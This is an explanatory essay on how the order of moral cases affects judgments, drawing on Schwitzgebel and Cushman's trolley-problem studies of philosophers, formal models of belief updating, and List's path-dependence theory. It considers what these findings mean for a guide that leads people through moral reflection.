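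Equivalent ratings are more common when Push comes first because Push affects verdicts on Switch more than Switch affects verdicts on Push. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, and the last row contains only 91 people. Philosophers were also about as susceptible to order effects as the other groups in the action and omission cases and the moral luck cases. Across all the cases, philosophers' order effects were slightly larger, though the difference was only marginally significant.

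At the end of the experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing that death as a side effect of saving them. They counted "worse" as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push before Switch.

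The gap was wider when the moral luck cases were also ordered to have the same effect. When both pairs were in the order that encourages people to distinguish between the two cases in a pair, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. By this point everyone had read every case, so the groups had the same information and differed only in the order they had received it.

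Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine didn't shift in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects many of them never connected the abstract question with the stories they had read earlier. Philosophers did see the connection, and Schwitzgebel thinks this made them more prone to the shift, because they chose a principle that justified verdicts the order had partly shaped.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's post objected that this treats the proper method of ethics as a fallacy. On many views, people should look for principles that fit their verdicts about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that a philosopher who works backwards from verdicts might still arrive at a true principle and defend it well. But a principle adjusted to fit a verdict is only as good as the verdict, and these verdicts depended partly on the order the experimenters chose for the cases, which the philosophers themselves wouldn't accept as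 a reason.

The results on principles were mixed, however. Philosophers' endorsement of a principle about moral luck also depended on order, but their endorsement of one about actions and omissions didn't. The reverse was true of non-philosophers. The order of the moral luck cases also affected philosophers' views on double effect, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman hadn't predicted.

It's also unclear how many philosophers the order affected. Rini takes the difference between 70% and 28% to mean that 42% would have answered differently in the other order, which leaves a majority unaffected. But because the two percentages come from separate groups, 42% is only the smallest share that fits the data. The results therefore don't establish that a majority was unaffected, though they allow for it.

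### Trying to make the effect smaller

In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, from university departments they hadn't contacted before. Of the philosophers, 94% had a PhD, and 104 were philosophy professors who specialised in ethics.

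Half the participants were in a reflection condition. The instructions told them that the researchers were particularly interested in their considered responses. After each case, a message asked them to think about arguments for and against the action, and about how they would respond to variants of the case or to different descriptions of it. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds, with the case still on the screen, before they could answer, and could take as long as they liked after that. The other half got no special instructions.

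Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman deliberately kept the stories close to the famous versions, so that a philosopher who read one would recognise the trolley problem and could guess what was coming next. These are the average ratings, where 4 means neither good nor bad and higher numbers are worse:

| Case | In first place | In second place |
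|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

On average, people thought flipping the switch was somewhat good if they judged it first and very slightly bad if they judged it second. Ratings of Push and Drop also shifted toward the milder verdict on Switch. The shift in Push was small enough that the smaller experiments with the general public could easily have missed it.

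Order also affected whether people distinguished between the cases. They rated Push and Switch equivalently 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, which don't differ in physical contact, the figures were 46% and 70%.

The reflection instructions did make people think for longer. The median time to answer the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds without the instructions, and for the second case it was 66 seconds, compared with 34. The instructions also changed people's answers. Those who reflected judged Push and Drop more harshly, and only 39% of them gave equivalent ratings to the two cases they read, compared with 54% of the others. But the researchers detected no reduction in how much people's answers depended on which case they read first.

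### Did philosophers do any better?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude that philosophers and other academics showed order effects of about the same size. How far this can be trusted depends on the study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if one exists. The researchers calculated a 95% chance of detecting a difference, expressed as an odds ratio, that corresponds roughly to order shifting the share of equivalent ratings from 33% to 66% among other academics but only from 43% to 56% among philosophers. So the study would very probably have shown a benefit if philosophical training removed well over half of the order effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

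There is some evidence that order affects philosophers less than other academics. The reported subgroup percentages imply that order shifted philosophers' equivalent ratings by about 14 percentage points overall, from 39% to 53%. The shift for other academics works out at about 27 points. The researchers mention a trend towards smaller effects in philosophers but don't count it as significant, because a trend that strong would appear about 8% of the time if the groups were alike. The average ratings of individual cases showed no clear difference between the groups, and in the 2012 study the shift was, if anything, larger for philosophers. Together, the two studies show that philosophers are not immune to order effects, though they may be modestly less susceptible.

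In the 2015 study, 26% of the specialists in ethics rated the two cases equivalently when Switch came first, compared with 56% when Push or Drop came first. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The analysis included only 99 specialists, about 50 for each order, which is too few to conclude that studying ethics makes people more susceptible to order effects. The true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 48 points among the specialists and from about 0 to 20 points among the other philosophers.

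The researchers also made eleven comparisons of this kind between subgroups of philosophers. The difference between specialists and the rest had a p-value of 0.06, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 6% of the time. If there were no real differences to find, the probability that at least one of eleven independent comparisons would look this strong is about a half. Expertise in ethics didn't make the effect disappear, though, since the specialists' shift of 30 points is too big to be due to chance.

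Schwitzgebel and Cushman used the same approach to examine familiarity and stable opinions. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them beforehand, and 20% considered themselves experts on them. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers, and all leaned towards larger ones. The study was likely to detect only big differences between such subgroups, so having a stable opinion might still protect slightly against order effects. But if it protected strongly, we would expect the results to at least lean towards smaller effects.

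### The effect on principles did not replicate

In the 2015 study, the order of the cases made no detectable difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. Endorsement was 59% when Switch came first and 62% when Push or Drop did, a slight difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anywhere from a 12-point shift in that opposite direction to a 6-point shift in the predicted one. This range excludes a 16-point shift like the one in the first study, at least under the conditions of the 2015 study.

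The second study differed from the original. Philosophers answered two questions about disasters between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, there were no moral luck cases, and half of the participants were instructed to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman checked the philosophers whose situation was most like that of the original participants, but there were only 66 of them, and their result is compatible with both the original 16-point shift and no shift. So it's well established that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases, but not that the change spreads to the principles they hold.

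The choice of cases did seem to affect philosophers' views on one principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming someone face to face to help several others is better or worse than doing so less personally. Of the philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% said that the face-to-face way was better, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. This difference came from the case they had seen, not the order, and it's a single result among many. But a reflection guide chooses both the cases and their order, so it could influence people through both choices.

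### Order effects and other biases

The two questions about disasters also tested for a framing effect, in which a different description of the same facts changes people's choices. In one question, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each option, and others read how many would die.

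Among philosophers answering their first question of this kind, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% did when they were described in terms of people dying. For other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. When participants then answered a similar question with the opposite wording, the first wording still influenced their choices in the same direction. So philosophers also showed an order effect outside trolley problems, on a question about risk, and it was about as large as that of the other academics.

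Peter Unger argued in the 1990s that people would stop objecting to pushing somebody in front of a train if the story included extra options that have no bearing on whether pushing is right. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested this on lay people and expert moral philosophers and found that adding such options raised the ratings for pushing. Verdicts on Push hardly depend on which cases come before it, but they do depend on which other options are available, and conversations about real decisions usually involve adding and dropping options.

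Horvath and Wiegmann then ran a larger, preregistered experiment on five biases, none of which concerned the order of cases. In one scenario, Carl is on a pier watching a shark swim towards five swimmers. He can attract it with loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman who is in the way. Participants said whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the version they read.

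With the five scenarios combined, the wording or set-up influenced both moral philosophers and lay people, and the somewhat smaller influence on philosophers wasn't significantly different. In the individual scenarios, philosophers were clearly susceptible only to the framing in the disease problem, while lay people were also susceptible to the wording about the shark. Horvath and Wiegmann take the shark result as a real advantage for philosophers, though they accept that it would no longer be significant after a correction for the number of tests.

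*Moral Intuitions: Are Philosophers Experts?* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) found that philosophers answer differently depending on whether they imagine themselves or somebody else in the situation. Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment was large enough to detect such an effect but didn't find it in either group, and they think it probably doesn't exist.

This makes it hard to give a general verdict on the expertise defence. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2020) argues against accepting or rejecting the defence wholesale and recommends testing one kind of expertise at a time. Horvath and Wiegmann's results support that advice, but they point out that it should not reassure philosophers much. Philosophers can't tell from the armchair which biases they avoid, so they would need the experiments to know which of their intuitions to trust. This conclusion is more persuasive because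 Horvath had defended philosophical expertise a decade earlier.

### Familiar cases and stable opinions

Rini thinks it is odd to test philosophers on cases they already know. If you asked Peter Singer whether someone can consistently save a drowning child and give nothing to relieve global poverty, it would be very strange if he had to work out an answer, because he has written about this for over forty years. By the same reasoning, a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem many times should simply report an opinion formed years before, which the order of the questions in a survey can't change.

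But order did change philosophers' answers, so Rini looks for an explanation. Schwitzgebel and Rini both think it unlikely that some participants weren't really philosophers or weren't paying attention. In a reply to critics, Schwitzgebel (2015) points out that most of the philosophers in the first study responded within days of an email to their department, and that the median response times, 40 seconds for the first case and 34 for the second, are long enough for a thoughtful answer to a short scenario.

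Rini finds it more plausible that many philosophers have never settled on an answer, or that their answers vary between occasions. In a survey of professional philosophers that allowed responses such as "leaning towards" an option, fewer than half simply accepted or rejected diverting the trolley. An undecided philosopher may pick an answer only because the experiment requires one. And if philosophers know that their intuitions about a case waver, they can avoid relying on them. Rini cites a study by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order affected ordinary people's confident verdicts less than their hesitant ones. On this view, order effects would be a serious problem only for philosophers who wrongly think their verdicts are stable.

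Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about stability in their second study because they had seen an early version of this argument. Since the results lean against Rini's argument, Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers mostly can't tell whether their own opinions are stable. Rini isn't convinced, because few academics like to say that their professional opinions are unstable, so many of those who claimed stability may not have meant much by it. Rini would prefer to find philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their work, ask how confident they are in it, and then test them twice, some time apart.

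This would be a better test, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared different people in different orders and never observed the same philosopher changing sides. They doubt that order affects everyone. They wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, for instance, to think that Push and Switch are equivalent in one order and different in the other. But few users of a reflection guide will have spent years writing about the question that's bothering them, and people who have already made up their minds are less likely to ask about it.

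Horvath raised a different worry in a comment on Schwitzgebel's reply. Philosophers seldom consider several cases in quick succession without any context or guiding question, so an effect found in this artificial setting may rarely occur in their actual work. Schwitzgebel agreed that the setting is artificial, which is a fair reason to worry less about what the results mean for philosophical research. A conversation with a reflection guide is closer to the experiment, since a guide may well present one case after another within a few minutes. Unlike the experiment, the conversation has a guiding question, but perhaps a question such as "does the same reason apply here?" strengthens the effect of the previous case.

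Two other critics, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, suggested that reading a pair of dilemmas is unlikely to have a lasting influence on what philosophers believe, and Schwitzgebel agrees. On this view, the point of the experiments is that a philosopher may answer one way today and another way next month. A temporary order effect matters more for someone who consults a guide to make a decision, because they may act on the conclusion before the effect wears off.

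### From fifteen seconds to a long conversation

An obvious objection to the 2015 study is that 15 seconds isn't much time for reflection. People took longer, but even 98 seconds is short compared with a seminar. Some philosophers defend their method by saying that the intuitions that count are those people have after careful reflection on a case, not their first reactions. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues examine this "reflection defence" in *On Second Thought*. In experiments of this kind, encouraging people to reason carefully often doesn't change their verdicts. If reflection doesn't change a verdict, it can't remove an order effect from it. But the encouragement in such experiments is usually brief too, so the same objection applies to them.

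None of these studies tested long reflection with a guide. People reflected alone, on one case at a time. Nobody raised objections, asked for their reasons or took them back to an earlier case, and they had no chance to reconsider the next day. An hour's discussion could quite possibly bring people to the same conclusion whichever case came first, because they would have time to compare each case with the others.

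The philosophers had already done a lot of reflection before they took part, much of it in conversation with teachers, colleagues and students. That reflection doesn't seem to have given many of them a fixed view of Switch, even among those who thought they had one. This is the closest these experiments come to evidence about long reflection, although the philosophers may not have spent much of that time on the trolley problem. Philosophers also tend to have a professional interest in unsettled questions, which may make their views less settled than those of someone who just wants to reach a decision.

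A longer conversation also contains more choices about order. In the 2012 study, the gap in philosophers' endorsement of double effect was 16 points based on the order of Push and Switch alone, and 42 points when the moral luck cases shifted answers in the same direction. If such influences add up, a guide that takes a user through a dozen cases could influence the conclusion more than one that uses two. The second study left out the moral luck cases, so it didn't test this. Since even the simple shift failed to replicate, the idea that order effects accumulate is only a guess, though one worth testing.

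The philosopher Mike Otsuka has suggested that the order of cases might have influenced moral philosophy as a whole. Many philosophers accept turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case, where the side track leads back towards the five, but they usually meet this case after Switch. Otsuka taught a class of undergraduates a case like Push first and then a version of the loop, and most of those who gave an opinion rejected turning the trolley. He had no comparison class, so this evidence is anecdotal. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and noticed no strong relationship between the order in which writers presented the cases and the conclusions they reached.

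Another reader of Schwitzgebel's post wondered what would happen if philosophers learned about order effects and could then reconsider their answers. A reflection guide could easily tell users that the earlier case may have influenced them and ask whether they want to change an answer. Schwitzgebel thought a warning could plausibly reduce the effect. But it might also remind people that they ought to be consistent, and if they judge Switch like Push partly because they want to be consistent, the warning could make the effect larger.

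## When a change with order is a mistake: formal accounts

Someone who judges Switch more harshly after reading Push may have learned something from Push, and learning isn't usually a mistake. Calling an order effect like this a bias assumes that order should make no difference. Formal models of belief help to separate learning from error because they specify what a person knows at each step and what they should conclude from it.

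### Bayesian updating gives the same result in either order

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone wonders whether a hypothesis H is true, and receives evidence E₁ and then E₂. For each piece of evidence, they multiply the odds on H by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false:

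final odds = starting odds × [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not H and E₁)]

The last ratio includes E₁ because the person already knows it when E₂ arrives. To see why order makes no difference, multiply the two probabilities that assume H is true:

P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁) = P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₂ | H) × P(E₁ | H and E₂)

The middle term is the probability of getting both pieces of evidence if H is true, and it doesn't depend on which came first. The same holds for the probabilities if H is false, so both orders give the same final odds.

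For example, suppose a person starts 50% confident in H. One piece of evidence is three times as probable if H is true as if H is false, and another is three times as probable if H is false as if H is true. If the favourable evidence comes first, confidence rises to 75% and then returns to 50%. In the other order, it falls to 25% and then returns to 50%. The order affects the person's confidence after the first piece of evidence but not after both.

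The rule applies only if the order itself carries no information. A smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile, so people who see different sequences have different evidence. Experiments on order effects randomize the order, so it gives participants no evidence about right and wrong.

### What people could learn from the first case

An AB/BA difference doesn't necessarily break this rule. Ana judges Switch before she has seen Push, while Ben judges it afterward. They are like two Bayesians at different points in the sequence, and the mathematics doesn't require them to agree yet.

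Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, defend intuitions by distinguishing two kinds of effect. They call a difference in judgment that appears before everyone has seen all the material an updating effect, and one that remains afterwards a genuine ordering effect. They argue that critics of intuition have plenty of evidence of updating effects, which don't show that intuitions are unreliable, but much weaker evidence of genuine ordering effects. If updating effects were enough to make a source of belief unreliable, then perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning would be unreliable too, since they all show such effects. Horne and Livengood don't claim that updating effects are always rational, only that an updating effect isn't by itself a reason for distrust.

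Counting equivalent ratings has the same problem. Ana scored Switch before she knew about Push, so her two scores may differ only because she couldn't go back and change the first.

People could learn something about Switch from Push if it gives them a counterexample to the rule that they should always save the greater number. Horne and other colleagues tested this kind of learning by asking people how far they agreed with various controversial beliefs before and after they judged the organ transplant case. They hid that case among many others so that participants wouldn't guess its purpose, and reported that a single counterexample produced a stable change in belief.

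The asymmetry between Push and Switch seems to count against the learning account. If one verdict is evidence about the other, the relation should run both ways. Let s be a person's initial probability that Switch is permissible, p the probability that Push is wrong, and b the probability that both are true. Then:

- learning that Push is wrong changes s by (b − sp) / p
- learning that Switch is permissible changes p by (b − sp) / s

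The numerators are the same, so if the person expected the two verdicts about equally, the two shifts should be about equal. They should also be small if the person thought both verdicts were likely, because you can't learn much from a verdict you expected. For example, if s and p are both 80%, b can't be lower than 60%, so neither verdict can reduce the probability of the other by more than five percentage points.

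But people may learn something from a case besides its verdict. Push draws attention to a consideration, perhaps that nobody should be killed for the benefit of others. People judging Push have this in mind whichever case came first, but people judging Switch may have it in mind only if they've already read Push. This kind of learning would produce the asymmetry that the experiments found. A better test would be to ask people about Switch again after they have judged both cases. If they learned something from Push, those who started with Switch should now lower their rating of it to match the rating from those who started with Push.

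The learning account explains order effects in philosophers less well. Someone who has taught both cases for years gets no new information from reading Push again, yet philosophers who already knew the trolley problem showed order effects at least as large as those of other philosophers. Schwitzgebel makes this point in reply to Horne and Livengood, and adds that the 2012 result on the doctrine of double effect was a genuine ordering effect even by their definition, since the question came after all the cases. But that result failed to replicate in 2015, so the argument from familiar cases is stronger.

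Horne and Livengood could answer that a familiar case isn't always vivid. They mention, as a possibility and not as their own view, that participants' judgments may depend on how vividly they imagine each case. They also discuss Jeffrey conditionalization, a version of Bayesian updating for evidence that leaves a person uncertain. If an experience changes someone's confidence in a claim e, their confidence in another claim h becomes:

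new P(h) = old P(h | e) × new P(e) + old P(h | not e) × new P(not e)

Under this rule, order can matter. Suppose one glimpse of a cloth in dim light leaves you 70% sure that it's green, and another leaves you 40% sure. If each glimpse sets your confidence at that level regardless of what you believed before, you end up at the level set by the last one. But if each glimpse multiplies your odds by a fixed amount, as in ordinary Bayesian updating, order makes no difference. So whether a response to order is rational depends on whether the later experience should override the earlier one, which the formula alone doesn't settle. It's hard to see why picturing the hiker more vividly today than yesterday should count as a reason against flipping the switch.

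Being asked a question might also provide evidence. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021), co-written by de Barros, models each question as a small experiment in which people reflect on their own beliefs, and order effects appear even though people update by Bayes' rule. This could apply to philosophers who have never settled on a view of Switch, because they may find out what they think only when someone asks. It would explain why their answers vary, but it wouldn't give them a reason to prefer the answer that one order produced.

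Schwitzgebel and Cushman considered a rational explanation for the disease question too. People who read that a programme will save 200 lives may take this to mean at least 200, and those who read that 400 will die may assume at least 400. It would then make sense to choose the safe programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second. If so, the wording should influence answers to the second question of this kind as much as answers to the first, but answers to the second were consistently closer to an even split. The researchers accept that some other rational explanation might work.

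### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model in 1992 of how people actually update their beliefs. People in this model keep a running belief and adjust it after each new piece of evidence. Belief S runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and evidence e runs from −1 to +1:

- after favourable evidence: new S = S + β(1 − S)e
- after unfavourable evidence: new S = S + αSe

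α and β measure how sensitive the person is to unfavourable and favourable evidence respectively, with 1 as full sensitivity. In the formulas, the size of an adjustment depends on how far the belief can still move in that direction. Ibrahim and Shehata explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the stronger a belief is, the more it falls after negative information and the less it rises after positive information.

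Suppose Ana is undecided about a moral claim, with a belief of 0.5. She hears an argument for it with strength +0.5 and an argument against it with strength −0.5, and she is fully sensitive to both.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

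Ana ends up leaning against the claim in one order and towards it in the other. A Bayesian who made the same first move, from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25, would return to 0.5 after an equally strong argument on the other side. Ana overshoots 0.5 because the first argument has moved her away from the middle, which gives the second, equally strong argument more room to push her back.

With one argument on each side, the gap between the two final beliefs is αβ times the product of the arguments' strengths, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It doesn't depend on where the person started. If both arguments point the same way, the gap is zero, because each one removes a fixed proportion of the remaining distance to certainty, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out this prediction for auditors, who evaluate a long series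 of documents one by one.

Unlike the learning account, this model describes a mistake. Both versions of Ana have heard both arguments, and each gives more weight to the one she heard last only because it came last. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments in which people gave too much weight to the latest item when the evidence conflicted, and more so when the items were further apart in value. This happened even after training designed to help them understand the task.

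Not everyone makes this mistake. Sarnoff compared people's updating with a statistical benchmark and found order dependence in only a quarter to a third of participants, who overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed. The average response was close to the benchmark. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, suggest that studies of legal decisions disagree about order effects partly because some ask for a judgment after every piece of evidence and others only at the end.

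The model applies more naturally to arguments about a single claim than to trolley cases. If Push is evidence against sacrificing one person for five and Switch is evidence in favour, the model implies that the last case should have the most influence on someone's general view. It does not explain the asymmetry between Push and Switch. It does imply that a reflection guide could influence the user by choosing whether a strong argument or a strong objection comes last, even if it presents both fairly.

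### Three claims that can't all be true

Order can change a conclusion even if nobody misjudges the strength of any evidence. Suppose Ana is inclined to accept each of these claims when she considers it by itself:

- Switch is permissible.
- Push is wrong.
- Nothing morally relevant separates the two cases.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. Now suppose Ana considers the claims one at a time, keeps the first two, and gives up the third because it contradicts them. There are six possible orders:

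| First two claims, in either order | Claim she gives up | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Switch is permissible; Push is wrong | Nothing relevant separates them | The cases differ morally, as the doctrine of double effect implies |
| Switch is permissible; nothing relevant separates them | Push is wrong | Both actions are permissible |
| Push is wrong; nothing relevant separates them | Switch is permissible | Both actions are wrong |

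Each position is consistent and has serious defenders. Ana makes no logical mistake in reaching any of them, and her initial inclinations are the same in all six orders. The position she reaches depends only on which claim comes last.

List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, gives a general theory of path-dependent decision processes, in which the end result depends on the order of the steps. A person in List's model has an initial disposition on every proposition, the answer they would give if they considered it alone. They then follow a "priority-to-the-past" rule. If the propositions they have already accepted settle the next one, they accept what follows logically, even if it goes against their disposition. Otherwise they follow their disposition. The propositions they accept are therefore always consistent with one another.

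List's 2002 working paper of the same name illustrates this with compulsory national service. Someone finds it plausible that young people should be free to decide their own plans after school, and that if so, compulsory service isn't justifiable. They also find it plausible that compulsory service reduces youth crime, and that if so, it is justifiable. If they consider the two claims about freedom first, they have to conclude that compulsory service is unjustifiable, but if they consider the two about crime first, they have to conclude the opposite. Both arguments are valid and start from premises the person was inclined to accept.

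List proves that a person can reach contradictory conclusions by different paths if, and only if, the propositions they are disposed to accept can't all be true. These propositions can conflict when taken together even if they don't include both a claim and its negation. In a weaker kind of path dependence, a person accepts a conclusion on one path and takes no view of it on another. This can happen to someone whose dispositions are consistent but who hasn't worked out what follows from them. They have no opinion if asked about the conclusion first, but they accept it if they have already accepted the premises.

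Gold and List (2002), in *Framing as Path-Dependence*, use the same theory to explain framing effects. Describing a problem differently may lead a person to consider the relevant propositions in a different order, and this can change the decision if their initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent.

This suggests a different interpretation of the changing verdicts in order experiments. Schwitzgebel takes them as a sign that philosophers' opinions are unstable, but in List's model the dispositions never change. The Experimental Philosophy Blog makes a similar point about problems such as moral luck. A person can have three stable but mutually inconsistent intuitions without noticing. When they have to choose, the intuition they give up varies.

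The model doesn't fit the experiments perfectly. It predicts that if Ana believes from the start that the cases don't differ in any relevant way, approving of the switch first will lead her to approve of pushing. Few people do this, since verdicts on Push hardly change with order. Some dispositions are evidently stronger than others, and the priority-to-the-past rule doesn't account for this.

The rule also isn't always sensible. List thinks it is most plausible when earlier commitments deserve priority, as with legal precedents or a government's promises, or when people consider the more fundamental claims first. But in moral reflection, someone who discovers a conflict can usually reopen any of the three claims and ask which they have the best reason to keep. Doing so is part of the search for reflective equilibrium, though it might not lead to the same result from every starting point.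 The mistake in the example is to treat a claim as better supported because it came up earlier. Choosing one of the three positions isn't a mistake in itself.

List also shows that path dependence lets whoever sets the agenda influence the result by choosing the order of the propositions, without giving anyone new information or changing any initial disposition.

### Do order effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

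The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that these effects undermine moral intuitions more generally. He counts the effects of both order and wording as framing effects, and says moral intuitions are unreliable when they are subject to framing effects. This happens in many circumstances, he argues, and we ought to know that it does. He concludes that in those circumstances, nobody is justified in holding a moral intuition unless they can support it with other beliefs. He is arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without being inferred from anything else.

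In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replies that the size of the effects matters. Perception sometimes goes wrong too, but hardly anyone concludes that we should never trust our eyes. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief isn't justified if its probability of error is as high as 45%, but he doesn't calculate the probability of error that framing produces, which Demaree-Cotton tries to do. In her terminology, a frame determines someone's belief if they would have reached an incompatible belief had only the frame been different. She estimates how often this happens from the gap between the groups in an experiment.

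One of Demaree-Cotton's examples comes from a 1996 study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man selling a car lies about a defect to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of the participants who read the stranger version first, 88% judged the lie to a friend worse than the lie to a stranger. Of those who read the friend version first, only 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes from this 22-point gap that there is a 22% chance that order determined a given person's answer.

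She repeats this for the studies of moral framing that report suitable figures. Across about thirty statistically significant effects, an average of 80% of people would have given the same answer under the other frame. She thinks 80% is probably enough to justify a belief until someone produces evidence against it. The larger experiment Schwitzgebel and Cushman published later fits her average well, with shifts of 21 and 24 points in equivalent ratings.

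However, the 80% figure is only an upper bound on the share of people unaffected by order, because a comparison of separate groups shows only the smallest share that order could have affected. Nor is it the share of verdicts that are right. Someone whose yes-or-no verdict depends on order is still right in one of the two orders, so if 20% of people are like this and half of them see each order, order makes about 10% of verdicts wrong. A reliable judgment needs to be stable, but verdicts that order doesn't change may still be wrong for other reasons.

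Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that several influences might act on a judgment at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which is above Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. When she wrote, nobody had studied how such influences combine. Schwitzgebel raises a related worry about long arguments. A 20% chance that one verdict is unstable may be tolerable, but if an argument depends on three such verdicts and they vary independently, the chance that all three are stable is only about even.

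It is also unclear whether everyone is affected some of the time or some people are affected nearly all the time, because both would produce the same averages. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that comparing different groups can't give an accurate estimate of how far framing effects extend. They tested the same people under different framings for four types of effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, which is a more modest claim than one about moral intuitions in general.

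*Reliable but not home free* (2016) accepts, for the sake of argument, that most people's verdicts stay on the same side however a case is framed, but objects that framing also changes how strong their intuitions are. Philosophers who weigh intuitions against each other need to know the strength of each one as well as its direction. Likewise, if Ana decides to give up whichever of her three claims seems weakest, and the order has affected how weak each one seems, she may give up a different claim than she would have in another order, even if none of her initial verdicts has reversed.

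Demaree-Cotton expects weaker order effects outside the laboratory. Research in other areas finds that framing matters less when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake, and most of the moral experiments use strange dilemmas that participants have no settled view about. She also raises the possibility that order only makes people more cautious about actions they would otherwise permit, which might make the errors more tolerable. But refusing to flip the switch leaves five people to die, so it's a cautious choice only for someone who already thinks that killing is worse than letting die.

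Sinnott-Armstrong and Demaree-Cotton do not say exactly how reliable a judgment has to be. Demaree-Cotton mentions a reviewer's suggestion that important beliefs may need to be more reliable than trivial ones. On that view, an 80% chance that order made no difference could be enough for an opinion about a thought experiment but too low for a decision about a relative's medical treatment.

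## Whether ideal reflection would end in the same place whatever the order

Participants in order experiments think about each case for a minute or two. If they could think for as long as they liked and knew every relevant fact, the influence of the first case might fade. Or it might last, because an early conclusion can change which later conclusions seem attractive. This matters for judging a reflection guide, because if every careful route would lead Ana to the same view of Push and Switch, a guide is accurate when it brings her closer to that view. If careful routes lead to different views, it isn't clear what the guide should be accurate about.

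Nobody can run an experiment on unlimited reflection, so the evidence comes from philosophical arguments and computer simulations.

### What a person would want with full information

Some philosophers define a person's good by the result of ideal reflection. On these full-information accounts, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, in imagination as well as intellectually (summarised in Norlin 1995, a review of an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati). Richard Brandt published a version in 1979 and Peter Railton another in 1986. The accounts explain how people can be wrong about their own good. For example, someone who wants to be a barrister because she pictures herself making speeches might lose interest if she knew what the work was like.

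The definition works only if there is one thing she would want. In the mid-1990s David Sobel, Rosati and Don Loeb each gave reasons to doubt this.

Sobel's argument is about comparing whole lives. A description may leave out what a life is like from the inside, so the fully informed adviser would have to experience each life. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones, because someone who has already been a surgeon in a big city can't find out what it's like to know nothing beyond one village. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and regains all her memories at the end, she may have judged the same life differently at different times, and Sobel sees no reason to treat one of those judgments as the correct one.

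Rosati and Loeb raise the problem of order more directly. People's reactions to facts can depend on how they learn them and on what they learned before. Two advisers could start as the same person, become fully informed, and still want different things. A defender of the account can't pick the order that leads to what is really good for the person, because the account is supposed to define what is good for them.

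Bayesian updating gives the same answer whichever order the evidence comes in, but that result covers only how probable a claim is, given the evidence. It doesn't determine how a person's desires should respond once she knows all the facts, so two people could agree about every probability and still want different lives.

Defenders have replied to several of these criticisms. According to Beaulieu (1997), Rosati argues that the judgments of our fully informed selves have no authority over us, because the accounts identify a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are part of her motivations, so the accounts can include them. Rosati also relies on the idea that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it. Sarch (2010) concludes that all five of Rosati's arguments for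 this idea fail. But the problem of order doesn't depend on either point. Including Ana's ideals doesn't help if the order in which she learns things also changes her ideals.

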